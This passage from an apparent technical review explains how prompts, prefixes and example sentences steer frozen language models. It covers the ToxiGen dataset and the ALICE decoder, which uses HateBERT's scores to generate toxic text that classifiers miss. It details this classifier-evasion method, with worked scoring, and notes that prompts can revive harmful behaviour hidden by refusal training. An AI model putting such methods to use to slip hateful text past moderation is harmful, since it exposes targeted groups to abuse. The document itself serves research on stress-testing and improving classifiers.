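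They prove that such a pair of texts exists for any single layer that meets certain conditions, including full-rank attention matrices and embeddings with enough dimensions. They also tested this with ten-dimensional embeddings and three datasets of this kind. Beyond a certain length, longer prompts stopped reducing the error. Training the MLP's weights, either fully or with LoRA, brought the error almost to zero.

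The negative result doesn't conflict with the universality theorem. Under that theorem, *some* transformer, with many layers designed for the purpose, can be prompted to implement any function in a large class. The negative result is that, for a *given* layer, there is a dataset that no prompt can make it fit. Hsu and Lai's single-layer result is consistent with this because their function depends only on the token that is attending to the others. In the impossible example, that token stays the same and only its neighbour changes.

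The negative result is also about whether a layer can output exact vectors, whereas steering only has to make some words more likely than others. It covers one layer, while real models have dozens. For deeper models, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove a weaker result: if no layer's attention or MLP step can stretch the distance between two inputs, even slightly, then no prompt can make two different inputs give the same output. However, they can guarantee that attention meets this condition only while the prompt's values are small enough. When they tuned a prompt for LLaMA 7B, its values kept growing until the loss levelled off. This fits the idea that prompts need large values to overcome such limits, though the values could have grown for other reasons.

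### Choosing a skill and learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers trained to process lists of digits. Each row of the table gives accuracy on a task after training either a prefix or the weights:

| Tasks in the original training | Target task | Prefix | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort upward | Sort downward | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| Sort upward, sort downward, add 1, add 2 | Each of these four | 90–98% | high (all weights) |
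| The same four, 40 layers | Sort upward, then add 1 | 93% | not reported |
| The same four, 40 layers | Count equal digits | 1% | not reported |
| The same four, 4 layers | Count equal digits | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

The first model had one layer and had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest first, which a prefix can't bring about in a single layer. The second model had learned all four tasks, but nothing in its input indicated which one to perform, so it performed one more or less at random. Adding a prefix was enough to select the task. In the third case, the prefix combined two skills that the model already had.

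Counting equal digits turns 3, 5, 3 into 2, 1, 2. The task is easy enough for two layers to do exactly, but the original training didn't include it. In the last row, LoRA and the prefix had the same number of learned values, so the prefix's size alone doesn't explain its failure.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In a later version of their abstract, they weakened "cannot" to "may not be able to". They note that they studied toy problems and that how far these limits apply to large models is an open question.

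### Do prefixes change attention in large models?

In 2025, Wang, Chen and colleagues, who developed PrefixMemory-Tuning, argued in reply that prefixes do change attention patterns in deep models, so a failure to change them can't explain why prefix tuning does badly.

Their first piece of evidence is a set of attention maps from the last layer of large models before and after prefix tuning. They removed the prefix from each map and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, so the maps show relative attention among the text tokens, the quantity in Petrov and colleagues' theorem. The patterns changed considerably, but the maps cover only one example from each of two datasets.

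But the theorem assumes that the text's vectors are unchanged when they enter the layer. That is true in the first layer and false in the last. Petrov and colleagues themselves worked out what happens one layer further on. If *H* is the frozen matrix that computes attention scores in the second layer, and one leaves out the MLP in between, the score between positions *i* and *j* is proportional to

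$$\begin{aligned}o_i'^{\top}Ho'_j={}&\alpha_i\alpha_j\,b^\top Hb+(1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\,o_i^\top Hb\\&+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,b^\top Ho_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,o_i^\top Ho_j\end{aligned}$$

The term $b^\top Ho_j$ can increase attention to some tokens relative to others. Unlike training the weights, adding a prefix still can't change *H*, which sets how any two tokens of the text interact. So the attention maps don't refute the theorem, but they do show that we can infer little from it about the later layers of a deep model.

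The second piece of evidence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues, who compared the vectors in the 18th layer of Qwen2.5 3B before and after tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when nothing has changed. LoRA scored 0.998. Prefix tuning scored 0.880 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. These scores show that longer prefixes change these vectors more. They don't show that longer prefixes redirect the model's attention among the words of the text, although the researchers treat them as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns. By the equation for $o'_i$, a prefix can change a layer's output a lot while relative attention among those words stays exactly the same.

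They attribute the weakness of prefix tuning to the trade-off described in the previous section, in which the prefix and the text compete for attention. Li and Liang saw a hint of this in 2021. Performance rose up to a prefix length of 200 for summaries and 10 for turning tables into text, then dropped slightly, though overfitting could also cause that drop. PrefixMemory-Tuning removes the competition and does much better than plain prefix tuning, but it also replaces the prefix with a more flexible trainable matrix, so the improvement could come from either change. The trade-off is plausible and compatible with the limits that Petrov and colleagues describe.

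### A prompt as evidence

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what prompts can do without examining the model's layers. A model trained on sequences from many sources predicts better if it infers which source it is dealing with and updates that inference with every token. The optimal predictor is Bayesian: it starts with a *prior*, which reflects how common each source was in training, and gives more weight to the sources that make the observed tokens likely. A prompt then acts as invented evidence about the source.

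They tested this with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For such coins, the ideal prediction after *k* heads in *n* flips is

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Soft prompts can put a network into internal states that no short sequence of real tokens produces. Suppose someone wants the model to behave as if every coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips gives heads a probability of 21/102, or 20.6%, and later flips barely change that. A six-flip prompt can't do as well, since one head gives 25% and no heads gives 12.5%. But a soft prompt of six vectors reached the ideal performance, beating every possible six-flip prompt.

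The second target was a mixture in which each sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. After six heads and four tails, the ideal predictor assigns a 94% probability to the 80% coin and a 76% chance to heads on the next flip. The original model, whose predictions allow for a coin of any bias, gives heads a 58% chance.

No sequence of flips can turn the original model into the ideal one for this mixture. After *k* heads and *m* tails, its belief in a coin with chance θ of heads is proportional to

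$$\theta^k(1-\theta)^m$$

This curve never has more than one peak, and the peak narrows as flips accumulate. The mixture needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing in between. A prompt can make the model predict as if the coin's bias is probably near 0.2, 0.8 or 0.5, but it can't make the model predict as if the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 and use the flips to determine which.

The proof covers prompts made of real coin flips, while the evidence on soft prompts is experimental. Soft prompts of 6 and 25 vectors both improved performance on the mixture, but neither reached the ideal. Tuning all the weights worked, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

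The result depends on what the model saw in training. If it had seen only those two coins, it would be an ideal predictor for the mixture without any prompt. Genewein and colleagues also show that prompts could make a theoretical predictor that considers every computable source produce any computable behavior, though they might have to be extremely long. A large language model falls between that predictor and the coin model, and nobody knows its prior well enough to say exactly what it excludes.

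In another experiment, they trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had no earlier skills to select. With these prompts, it predicted random coins and the two-coin mixture fairly well. Its predictions got worse quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning, whereas the trained network, prompted for a single coin, stayed close to ideal for 200. So soft prompts can sometimes create a behavior, at least in a tiny setting, though the one here was fragile.

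### Prompts made of ordinary text

Every hard prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made of the embeddings of its tokens, so the limits on soft prompts apply to hard prompts too. Hard prompts are also limited by the size of the vocabulary, since one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can select at most 32,000 different continuations. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single soft token can select any continuation. The difference was smaller in LLaMA 7B, where the 32,000 ordinary tokens led to 24,426 different continuations and a partial search over soft tokens found 46,812.

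In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) proved that deciding whether a hard prompt of reasonable length can make a given transformer perform a given task is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof encodes logic puzzles in specially built transformers, so it concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that a useful prompt for an ordinary task is hard to find.

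They also show that a hard prompt can be too short or too long. When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average probability of the answer's tokens, because its influence fades as the text grows. When the prompt is far longer than the answer, it outweighs the question, so an answer that is likely for one question is almost as likely for any other question of the same length that ends in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers. The theorems don't establish at what lengths the problems begin in a real model.

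Yu and colleagues measure fading by comparing the model's predictions with and without the prompt after the same earlier words. In actual use, the earlier words would differ, and the model continues from what it has already written. A prompt that directly changes only the first sentence of an answer can therefore still affect everything after it.

Finally, a prompt chosen because it works on a set of examples may fail on new ones. Guarding against this for every model and every kind of data requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula gives about 183,000 examples as the number needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a 20-token prompt's measured success rate is within ten percentage points of its true rate. That number allows for choosing the prompt from all possible prompts of that length. Testing a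 prompt written beforehand takes far fewer examples.

### What follows for toxic text

None of these theorems or toy experiments involves toxicity, so any conclusion about it is an inference. Models trained on web text have learned to write both insults and harmless prose, so steering between the two is more like choosing one of the four digit tasks than like learning to count equal digits. If so, soft prompts should be able to raise or lower toxicity, even in models where they are poor at teaching new skills.

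A prompt can probably only select between kinds of text that the model already distinguishes. Slurs are easy to tell apart from polite prose, but implicit toxicity may be harder because a demeaning sentence can look much like a friendly one. If the model's internal states barely separate the two, a prompt that favours harmless text may let implicit insults through.

Later text can also outweigh a prompt. In the coin example, a prompt of 2 heads and 18 tails lowers the predicted chance of heads to 14%, but 20 heads in a row then bring it back up to 55%. In the same way, a hostile opening or a long hostile conversation could override a prompt for harmless text. Soft prompts may keep their effect longer than written ones, since they aren't limited to what ordinary words can convey.

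A soft prompt leaves the weights that produce insults unchanged, so the model can produce insults again if someone removes the prompt or adds a stronger one.

Petrov and colleagues apply similar reasoning to models that companies have trained to refuse harmful requests. They argue that prompts can't create new harmful behaviors, so when a prompt gets such a model to misbehave, the training must have hidden the behavior without removing it. The experiment with random weights is a reason for caution about the claim that prompts can't create new harmful behaviors, at least for soft prompts. The argument is more convincing for fluent insults, because a model can hardly write them without having learned the language and stereotypes they rely on.

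## Steering with example sentences

Someone can also steer a frozen model without training anything, by showing it text of the kind they want. In *demonstration-based prompting*, the prompt consists of several sentences of one kind, and the model writes another. Here is an invented prompt in the format that Hartvigsen and colleagues used for ToxiGen:

```
- my neighbour uses a wheelchair and teaches chemistry at the high school
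- many blind people read braille and also listen to audiobooks
- a deaf architect designed the new community centre
- the library added a ramp so disabled visitors can use the front door
- people with disabilities work in every kind of job
-
```

The last line holds only a hyphen, so the model will most likely continue with a sixth item, probably a short lower-case sentence that mentions disability in the same matter-of-fact tone, such as "some people with limited mobility drive cars with hand controls". The program stops when the model starts a new line. The prompt contains no instruction. In Genewein and colleagues' Bayesian account, the five sentences are evidence about what kind of list this is.

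### Why ToxiGen is balanced and implicit

Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted to correct a flaw in toxicity classifiers, which often treat the mere mention of a minority group as a sign of hate. The flaw comes from the training data, which researchers had mostly collected from online platforms, often by searching for keywords. Minority groups often appear there as targets of abuse. In one earlier dataset, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic. A classifier can do well on such data by reacting to the name of the group, but it then flags harmless sentences about the group and misses demeaning ones that contain no slurs. Filtering a chatbot's output with such a classifier would block much of what the chatbot could say about minorities.

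The remedy was to have about as many harmless as toxic sentences for every group, so that the group's name doesn't help predict the label. Hartvigsen and colleagues also wanted implicit toxicity, which is hard to find by searching for offensive words. Generating the text by machine let them meet both goals and include groups that earlier datasets often neglected, such as Native Americans.

The 13 groups are Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, people with mental disabilities, and people with physical disabilities. Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately left out groups that have historically oppressed others.

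The dataset has 274,186 statements. Each group has between 10,091 and 11,596 statements from harmless prompts, and about as many from toxic ones. Top-k sampling produced 260,012 of the statements, and ALICE produced the other 14,174. The largest of the ten earlier datasets that Hartvigsen and colleagues list has 80,000 posts. Only 7.5% of those are hateful, and 26% are free of explicit language.

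### From seed sentences to prompts

The work of building the prompts went like this:

1. For each group, the researchers gathered a few harmless sentences from blog posts and news articles, and a few implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit.
2. They gave some of these sentences to GPT-3, read through many of its responses and added the best ones to the set.
3. They repeated this many times, using random subsets of the growing set as prompts and checking what came out. They ended up with 20 to 50 sentences per set and 26 sets, a harmless one and a toxic one for each group.
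4. To generate a statement, a program drew five sentences at random from one set, put a hyphen in front of each, and added a final hyphen for GPT-3 to continue.

In the third step, Hartvigsen and colleagues found it hard to assemble examples that consistently led GPT-3 to write harmless sentences about the intended group. They added GPT-3's own sentences to the sets of examples, which may have narrowed the dataset toward things that GPT-3 writes easily.

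The random draw adds variety, since five sentences can be chosen in 15,504 ways from a set of 20 and in about 2.1 million ways from a set of 50. According to the method description, every statement had its own draw. But the researchers released 26,000 prompts and said these were all of them, which is an average of more than ten statements per prompt.

Some of the harmless examples mention unpleasant subjects. In a sample prompt about Native Americans, one sentence names a stereotype to reject it, and another mentions killings in the 19th century. Such sentences suit the dataset's purpose because a classifier that reacts to single words is likely to flag them.

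### How often the output matched the examples

Hartvigsen and colleagues asked people how harmful each statement would be if a person had written it, and how harmful if an AI had. The scale ran from 1 (clearly harmless) to 5 (very offensive). They used the higher of the two answers and counted a statement as toxic above 3 and harmless below 3. The table shows how often statements made with top-k sampling had the intended label:

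| Sample | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 125 prompts, one statement each | 95.2% | 67.7% |
| About 4,560 statements drawn at random | 90.0% | 57.9% |

The two results for toxic prompts are compatible, because the smaller study had only 62 such prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The larger sample gives a more reliable estimate for the dataset.

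ToxiGen's labels come from the prompts, so its even balance reflects the mix of prompts, not how raters judged the statements. If half the prompts are toxic and 57.9% of those produce toxic statements, these make up 29% of the total. Harmless prompts that produced toxic statements add at most another 5%. By this estimate, raters would judge roughly a third of the top-k statements toxic. The figure was similar, at 30.2%, for 792 statements that Hartvigsen and colleagues set aside for testing, some of them from ALICE. They later released a second set of labels, predicted by a classifier they had trained on the human ratings.

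Human judgement is uncertain here. All three raters chose the same class for only 55% of the 792 test statements, although at least two agreed on 93%. The text was fluent, and most raters judged 90.5% of the statements to be human-written.

Control over the group was also imperfect. In the smaller study, 81% of the top-k statements mentioned the intended group. The rate was 97% for LGBTQ+ people, 91% for Mexican people and 90% for women, but only 72% for Latino, 71% for Asian and 67% for Jewish people. The 792 statements, which include both decoding methods, average about 61 per group, so small differences mean little. Some categories also overlap. A sentence meant to be about Asian people in general may mention only Chinese people, and a rater could reasonably count that as a miss.

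In the larger sample, at least one rater saw a reference to exactly the intended group in 70.4% of the top-k statements. If matching the intended group and matching the intended label were independent, about 63% of the statements from harmless prompts and about 41% of those from toxic prompts would match both.

### Why is control weaker toward toxicity?

Harmless prompts produced the intended kind of text more often than toxic prompts did, but that doesn't establish that harmless examples have a stronger effect on GPT-3. At most 10% of the statements were toxic with harmless examples, compared with 57.9% with toxic ones, so the choice of examples made a large difference. The toxic examples may account for most of that difference if GPT-3 usually writes harmless sentences about these groups anyway. Comparing the two effects would require knowing how often it writes toxic sentences about them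 without examples, which Hartvigsen and colleagues don't report.

No experiment has tested why toxic prompts fail so often. One of several plausible reasons is that toxic text is rare in training data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that name, estimates that about 0.2% of the documents in their training data are toxic. Meta scored each document by averaging over its lines, so a long page with a few hateful lines would not count. GPT-3's training data was different but also came largely from the web. If a model initially assigned a 0.2% probability to a toxic source, each of five examples would have to be about 3.5 times as likely to appear in a toxic source as in a harmless one to make the two sources equally probable.

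Implicitly toxic examples may not signal clearly that GPT-3 should write toxic text, since many of them resemble friendly sentences. GPT-3 could reproduce their topic and friendly tone without the insult. Slurs would be a much clearer signal, but Hartvigsen and colleagues chose examples without them.

Some of the apparent failures may also be toxic statements that the raters didn't recognise. In one example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, raters marked a warm thank-you message to a misogynist online movement as harmless, probably because they didn't know the movement's name. Such mistakes make toxic prompts look less successful than they are, and should be more common with subtle text.

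### Which examples, how many and in what order

ToxiGen's prompts all had five randomly drawn examples, so the dataset can't show how much the number, choice or order of examples matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number from 0 to 16. When the target was broad, a few examples brought most of the gain and further ones added little. When it was narrow, additional examples helped less and sometimes made steering worse, perhaps because the model also copied their accidental features. A hostile tone is a broad target, but an implicit insult to one group is a narrow one, so it isn't clear which pattern would hold for ToxiGen.

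The most thorough test of steering toxicity with examples aimed to reduce it. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to respond well to hateful remarks. Their examples came from a pool of about 42,000 short conversations in which one person says something hateful or otherwise unsafe and the other replies constructively. For each new remark, a program selected up to ten of these conversations and placed them before the remark.

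Models tend to match the tone of their input. Zhang and colleagues reported toxicity of over 98% when they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 toxic prompts. The prompts that Meade and colleagues used are also full of hateful remarks, but unlike ToxiGen's lists, they show a polite answer after each one, so the model has to continue that pattern instead of the tone.

Meade and colleagues mostly tested OPT, a family of models from Meta with no safety training, and used a classifier to judge whether the replies were safe. On remarks designed to provoke bad responses, OPT 6.7B gave safe replies 57.8% of the time without examples and 77.6% of the time with ten. On ordinary conversations, the share of safe replies also rose, from 83.2% to 89.9%.

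They then varied the examples:

- **Number.** More examples generally gave safer replies, up to the maximum of ten.
- **Choice.** Examples similar to the new remark worked better than random ones when the remark came from the same collection as the examples. On the provocative remarks, the advantage was less consistent. Ordinary conversations helped less than conversations with constructive replies.
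- **Order.** It made little difference, although earlier research on other tasks had found that it can matter.
- **Size of the pool.** Even with only ten conversations to choose from, the replies became substantially safer.

In another test, they shuffled the constructive replies among the examples, so that many no longer answered the remark before them. This did not worsen the results. Shuffling all the utterances, both hateful and constructive, had the largest effect. So the models may learn little more from the examples than that a hostile remark should get a constructive reply. That would explain why ten conversations are enough, and it suggests that examples are a poor way to convey a policy with fine distinctions.

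Safer replies can also be duller. Human judges compared replies from OPT 30B with and without examples. On the provocative remarks, they rated the replies with examples more constructive in 57% of cases, less constructive in 14%, and tied in the rest. They also rated the replies with examples more engaging, by 54% to 27%. On the other set of hateful remarks, however, they found the plain model's replies more engaging, by 46% to 35%. The judges agreed only weakly with one another about engagement, so neither engagement result is firm. The replies with examples were also more alike.

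Examples compared well with methods that require training. On the provocative remarks, OPT 6.7B reached 74.2% after training on safe replies and 79.8% with Director, a method that trains the model to lower the probability of toxic tokens. Examples were further behind when Perspective scored the replies, with 89.3% safe against 94.5% for training on safe replies and 97.5% for Director. But Perspective scores a reply without the remark it answers, so a reply that repeats a prejudice to reject it can look toxic.

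The examples made unsafe replies less frequent, but even with ten examples, the classifier judged more than a fifth of the replies to the provocative remarks unsafe. The test conversations were at most two exchanges long, so the tests don't show whether examples keep working when a user stays hostile for many turns.

### Examples and models trained to refuse

GPT-3 continued whatever list it received. Companies now train most of their public models further, to follow instructions and turn down harmful requests, and this training changes what toxic examples can do. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an openly released model of that name, gives results for ToxiGen's toxic prompts at each stage of training. The figures below are automatic scores for models with about 7 billion weights:

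| Model | Toxic output |
|---|---|
| OLMo, before further training | 81.4% |
| OLMo, trained on example answers to instructions | 14.4% |
| OLMo, also trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.0% |
| MPT Chat | 0.1% |
| RedPajama-INCITE Chat | 46.4% |
| Falcon Instruct | 70.7% |

Further training can therefore nearly eliminate the effect of toxic examples, but it didn't for Falcon and RedPajama, so the kind of training evidently matters. Llama 2 Chat's perfect score of zero on ToxiGen is weaker evidence of how it responds to other prompts, because Meta used ToxiGen to check its own safety work, as *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) points out.

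Meta reports between 14.5% and 26.1% toxic output on ToxiGen for Llama 2 and other models without further training, far below the 81.4% for untreated OLMo. Such a large gap probably comes more from differences in prompts, decoding and scoring than from differences between the models.

More recent toxicity rates are much higher than the 0.0%, 0.1% and 1.7% that *OLMo* reports for Llama 2 Chat, MPT Chat and the fully trained OLMo. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) tested instruction-trained models on prompts from ToxiGen and scored the responses with Perspective. It found toxic output in 39.5% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 37.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 33.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. Prompt format may explain much of the difference, because a model may continue a bare list but treat the same list in a chat message as a request it can refuse.

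Further training may also weaken steering by harmless examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between using examples to prompt a task the model can already do, such as translation, and using them to provide new information, such as how one person answers survey questions. In the second case, the model has to set aside its own tendencies to match the examples. They compared versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 before and after instruction training. On tasks that relied on new information, accuracy was significantly worse after the training in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in 7. On general ability tests, it was worse in 2 of 24 and better in 8.

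The losses in accuracy were sometimes small, as when Gemma's accuracy at predicting people's answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. The results were more one-sided for free text, which is closer to writing the next item in a list. The instruction-trained versions assigned lower probability to the real next item in 117 of 144 comparisons. Part of this may be overconfidence, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one wording gets a bad score whenever the real text differs. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the training gives models strong tendencies that examples can't easily override, or focuses too much on tasks with one right answer, but they didn't test these explanations.

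Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, looked at the cause more directly, though they steered with written instructions rather than examples. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The longer the training went on, the less often this worked. In most failures, the model could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested view. Much less often, it could tell but still gave the other answer. Training the models only to recognise the two views restored much of the lost control and left their default preference mostly intact.

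Toxicity may work differently. Zhang, Jiang and Zou also tested whether instruction-trained models could tell ToxiGen's toxic sentences from its harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B flagged all of the toxic sentences and only 1.1% of the harmless ones. Since the model can still tell them apart, when it stops continuing a list of toxic sentences, it is more likely because it has learned to refuse or change the tone.

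## Adversarial decoding with a toxicity classifier

About 5% of ToxiGen comes from ALICE (Adversarial Language Imitation with Constrained Exemplars), a decoder that keeps the example sentences in the prompt and also uses a toxicity classifier's score when choosing words. The prompt steers the text toward toxic or benign language, while the score steers it in the opposite direction. Hartvigsen and colleagues added the classifier because example sentences alone do nothing to make the text hard to classify. They wanted hard cases because every classifier has its own weak spots, which ordinary sentences may miss. In the notes to their code, they present ALICE as a tool for stress-testing a given moderation system and then improving it.

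### How ALICE chooses words

ALICE is a form of *constrained beam search*, which adds a condition to ordinary beam search, usually that the text must contain certain words or avoid them. ALICE's condition is softer. It doesn't require or forbid any particular wording, but gives each possible next token a score that combines two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(w_{i+1})=\lambda_L\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i})+\lambda_C\log p_{\mathrm{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

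Here $w_{0:i}$ is the text so far and $w_{i+1}$ is the candidate token. The language model supplies $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$, and the classifier supplies $p_{\mathrm{CLF}}$, the probability that the text with the new token belongs to the class the researchers want to reward, either "toxic" or "benign". Hartvigsen and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_C$, to 0.5 and used HateBERT as the classifier. HateBERT is a version of Google's BERT model retrained for abusive language, and it covers both direct and veiled insults.

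A statement then takes shape like this:

1. GPT-3 receives five example sentences and returns probabilities for the next token. OpenAI's interface didn't give access to the whole vocabulary, so ALICE works with the 100 most likely tokens.
2. The program removes tokens that already appear in the prompt, apart from some such as punctuation, to prevent copying. It draws candidates from the remaining tokens with top-k sampling, at a temperature of 0.9.
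3. HateBERT scores the text with each candidate token added.
4. The program combines the scores and keeps the ten best candidates.
5. It repeats these steps until the statement ends or reaches 30 tokens.

Suppose the prompt is toxic, the classifier rewards benign text, and three tokens are available:

| Token | Model probability | Benign score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.26 |
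| B | 0.15 | 0.80 | −1.06 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.99 | −1.96 |

Token B ranks first. With equal weights, the ranking is the same as multiplying the two probabilities, which gives 0.08 for A, 0.12 for B and about 0.02 for C. The model makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, but B's benign score is four times as high as A's. Token C has the best benign score but ranks last because it hardly fits the sentence. If the classifier's weight were 0.95 and the model's 0.05, C would rank first, and the text would soon stop making sense. With a beam of ten, A would probably survive this step too, but it would start the next one with a lower score than B.

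### Detoxified text or missed toxicity

Hartvigsen and colleagues ran ALICE in two set-ups, which they named after the classifier errors they hoped to provoke. To find *false negatives* (toxic text that the classifier passes), they used toxic prompts and rewarded the benign class. To find *false positives* (harmless text that the classifier flags), they used harmless prompts and rewarded the toxic class.

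With a toxic prompt, a high benign score can mean that the text is harmless and ALICE has detoxified the model's output. It can also mean that the text is toxic and the classifier has missed it. The search can't distinguish these cases because the score is its only measure of toxicity.

Small differences in probability can decide whether the search chooses a polite insult or a harmless remark. Suppose that, after a toxic prompt, GPT-3 gives a probability of 0.30 to a crude insult, 0.30 to the same insult in polite words, and 0.15 to a harmless remark, treating each as a single step for simplicity. If HateBERT's benign scores are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.90, the products are 0.03, 0.21 and 0.135. The search chooses the polite insult, although the harmless remark has a better benign score. If the prompt were a little less hostile and the harmless remark had a probability of 0.25, its product would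 be 0.225 and the search would choose it instead. In both cases the search rejects the crude insult, which is the one a classifier can detect.

ToxiGen takes its labels from the prompts, so if ALICE detoxifies a statement generated from a toxic prompt, ToxiGen still labels it toxic. A person therefore has to read the output to know whether it is toxic.

Similarly, when the prompt is harmless, the search may make the text more hostile, or it may find harmless sentences that HateBERT wrongly flags, such as ones that mention a group in an unusual context.

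### Two comparisons with top-k sampling

Hartvigsen and colleagues took 125 prompts, 62 toxic and 63 harmless, and generated one statement from each with ALICE and one with top-k sampling. Raters judged the 250 statements on the five-point scale described earlier. In a larger study, they collected ratings for 8,960 statements drawn at random from ToxiGen, split almost evenly between the two decoding methods. These statements did not come from matched prompts.

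| Measure | 125 matched prompts: top-k | 125 matched prompts: ALICE | Larger sample: top-k | Larger sample: ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts that gave toxic text | 67.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Harmless prompts that gave harmless text | 95.2% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| All statements that fooled HateBERT | 16.8% | 26.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Toxic statements that fooled HateBERT | not reported | not reported | 26.9% | 59.0% |
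| Harmless statements that fooled HateBERT | not reported | not reported | 11.4% | 15.5% |

Given the same toxic prompts, ALICE produced clearly less toxic text than top-k sampling. Raters judged 25 of its 62 statements toxic, against 42 for top-k sampling, and the average rating fell from 3.75 to 2.97. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Hartvigsen and colleagues interpret the lower average as a sign that ALICE produces more ambiguous sentences, but a mix of clearly harmless and clearly toxic sentences would also average about 3. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since raters found only 4% of the statements in ToxiGen's test set ambiguous.

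ALICE had much less effect in the other direction. Of the 63 harmless prompts, 58 still gave harmless text when the classifier rewarded toxicity, compared with 60 under top-k sampling. Five harmless example sentences evidently kept GPT-3's output harmless despite the classifier. One possible reason is that hostile continuations were rarely among the 100 tokens ALICE could choose from.

In the larger sample, ALICE's statements from toxic prompts were toxic more often than those from top-k sampling (66.9% vs. 57.9%). This appears to contradict the matched study. The small size of that study can't explain the difference, because getting only 25 toxic statements from 62 prompts would be extremely unlikely if ALICE's true rate were 66.9%. Something else must have differed between the studies, and the prompts are an obvious candidate. If the ALICE part of ToxiGen happened to use prompts that elicit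 toxic text more reliably, it could contain more toxic text even though ALICE makes the output of any given prompt less toxic.

Only the matched study can show how switching from top-k sampling to ALICE affects the toxicity of a prompt's output. The larger sample describes the dataset's contents more precisely.

The studies' results are much closer on how often the statements fooled HateBERT. In the matched study, 33 of ALICE's 125 statements (26.4%) fooled it, against 21 (16.8%) for top-k sampling, a difference that chance could explain. For the larger sample, rates are reported separately for toxic and harmless statements. If half its prompts were toxic, the overall rates were roughly 30% for ALICE and 16% for top-k sampling. By a similar estimate, about 39% of ALICE's statements from toxic prompts were toxic and got past HateBERT, compared with 16% for top-k sampling. ALICE was therefore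 a good source of toxic text that HateBERT misses, whatever the reason for the difference in toxicity.

*(De)ToxiGen*, Microsoft's announcement of the dataset, describes the random sample of about 4,500 statements per method and then gives the percentages from the 125 matched prompts as though they came from that sample.

### How much of the difference comes from the classifier?

ALICE and top-k sampling differ in more than the classifier. ALICE searches for high-scoring sequences with a beam of ten, while top-k sampling draws each token at random. ALICE also bars most tokens that appear in the prompt. Even the matched study compares the two procedures as a whole, so it can't show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from HateBERT's scores.

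The difference between beam search and top-k sampling matters most for fluency. Average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was 23.5 for ALICE's statements and 105.3 for those from top-k sampling. ALICE's perplexity was lower for all 13 groups, by a factor ranging from 2.6 for Latino people to about 6 for women and Asian people. Beam search favours high-probability text, so it would probably lower perplexity even without a classifier. The averages also leave out sentences with a perplexity above 500, roughly 10% of the dataset.

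Running the same beam search with $\lambda_C$ set to zero would separate the two effects. Hartvigsen and colleagues don't report such a test.

Results for a second classifier help to isolate HateBERT's role. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic statement a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the human-rated test set, HateBERT's AUC was 0.72 for statements from top-k sampling and 0.44 for those from ALICE, slightly worse than guessing. The AUC of ToxDectRoBERTa, a separate toxicity classifier, dropped only from 0.65 to 0.59. If ALICE's statements were harder for any classifier, both AUCs should have dropped by similar amounts. Most of the extra difficulty therefore seems specific to HateBERT, as one would expect from a search guided by its scores.

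Hartvigsen and colleagues also show sentences that fool five different systems, including Perspective and OpenAI's content filter. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each system fails. One of the five, a model called Delphi, didn't provide probabilities, so the researchers searched with OpenAI's filter instead.

### PPLM and GeDi: steering with the classifier's help

Researchers had used classifiers to guide decoding for several years before ALICE, usually to produce text that actually has the desired property. Those methods depend on the classifier being right, so they fail if it passes a disguised insult. ALICE is designed to find such errors.

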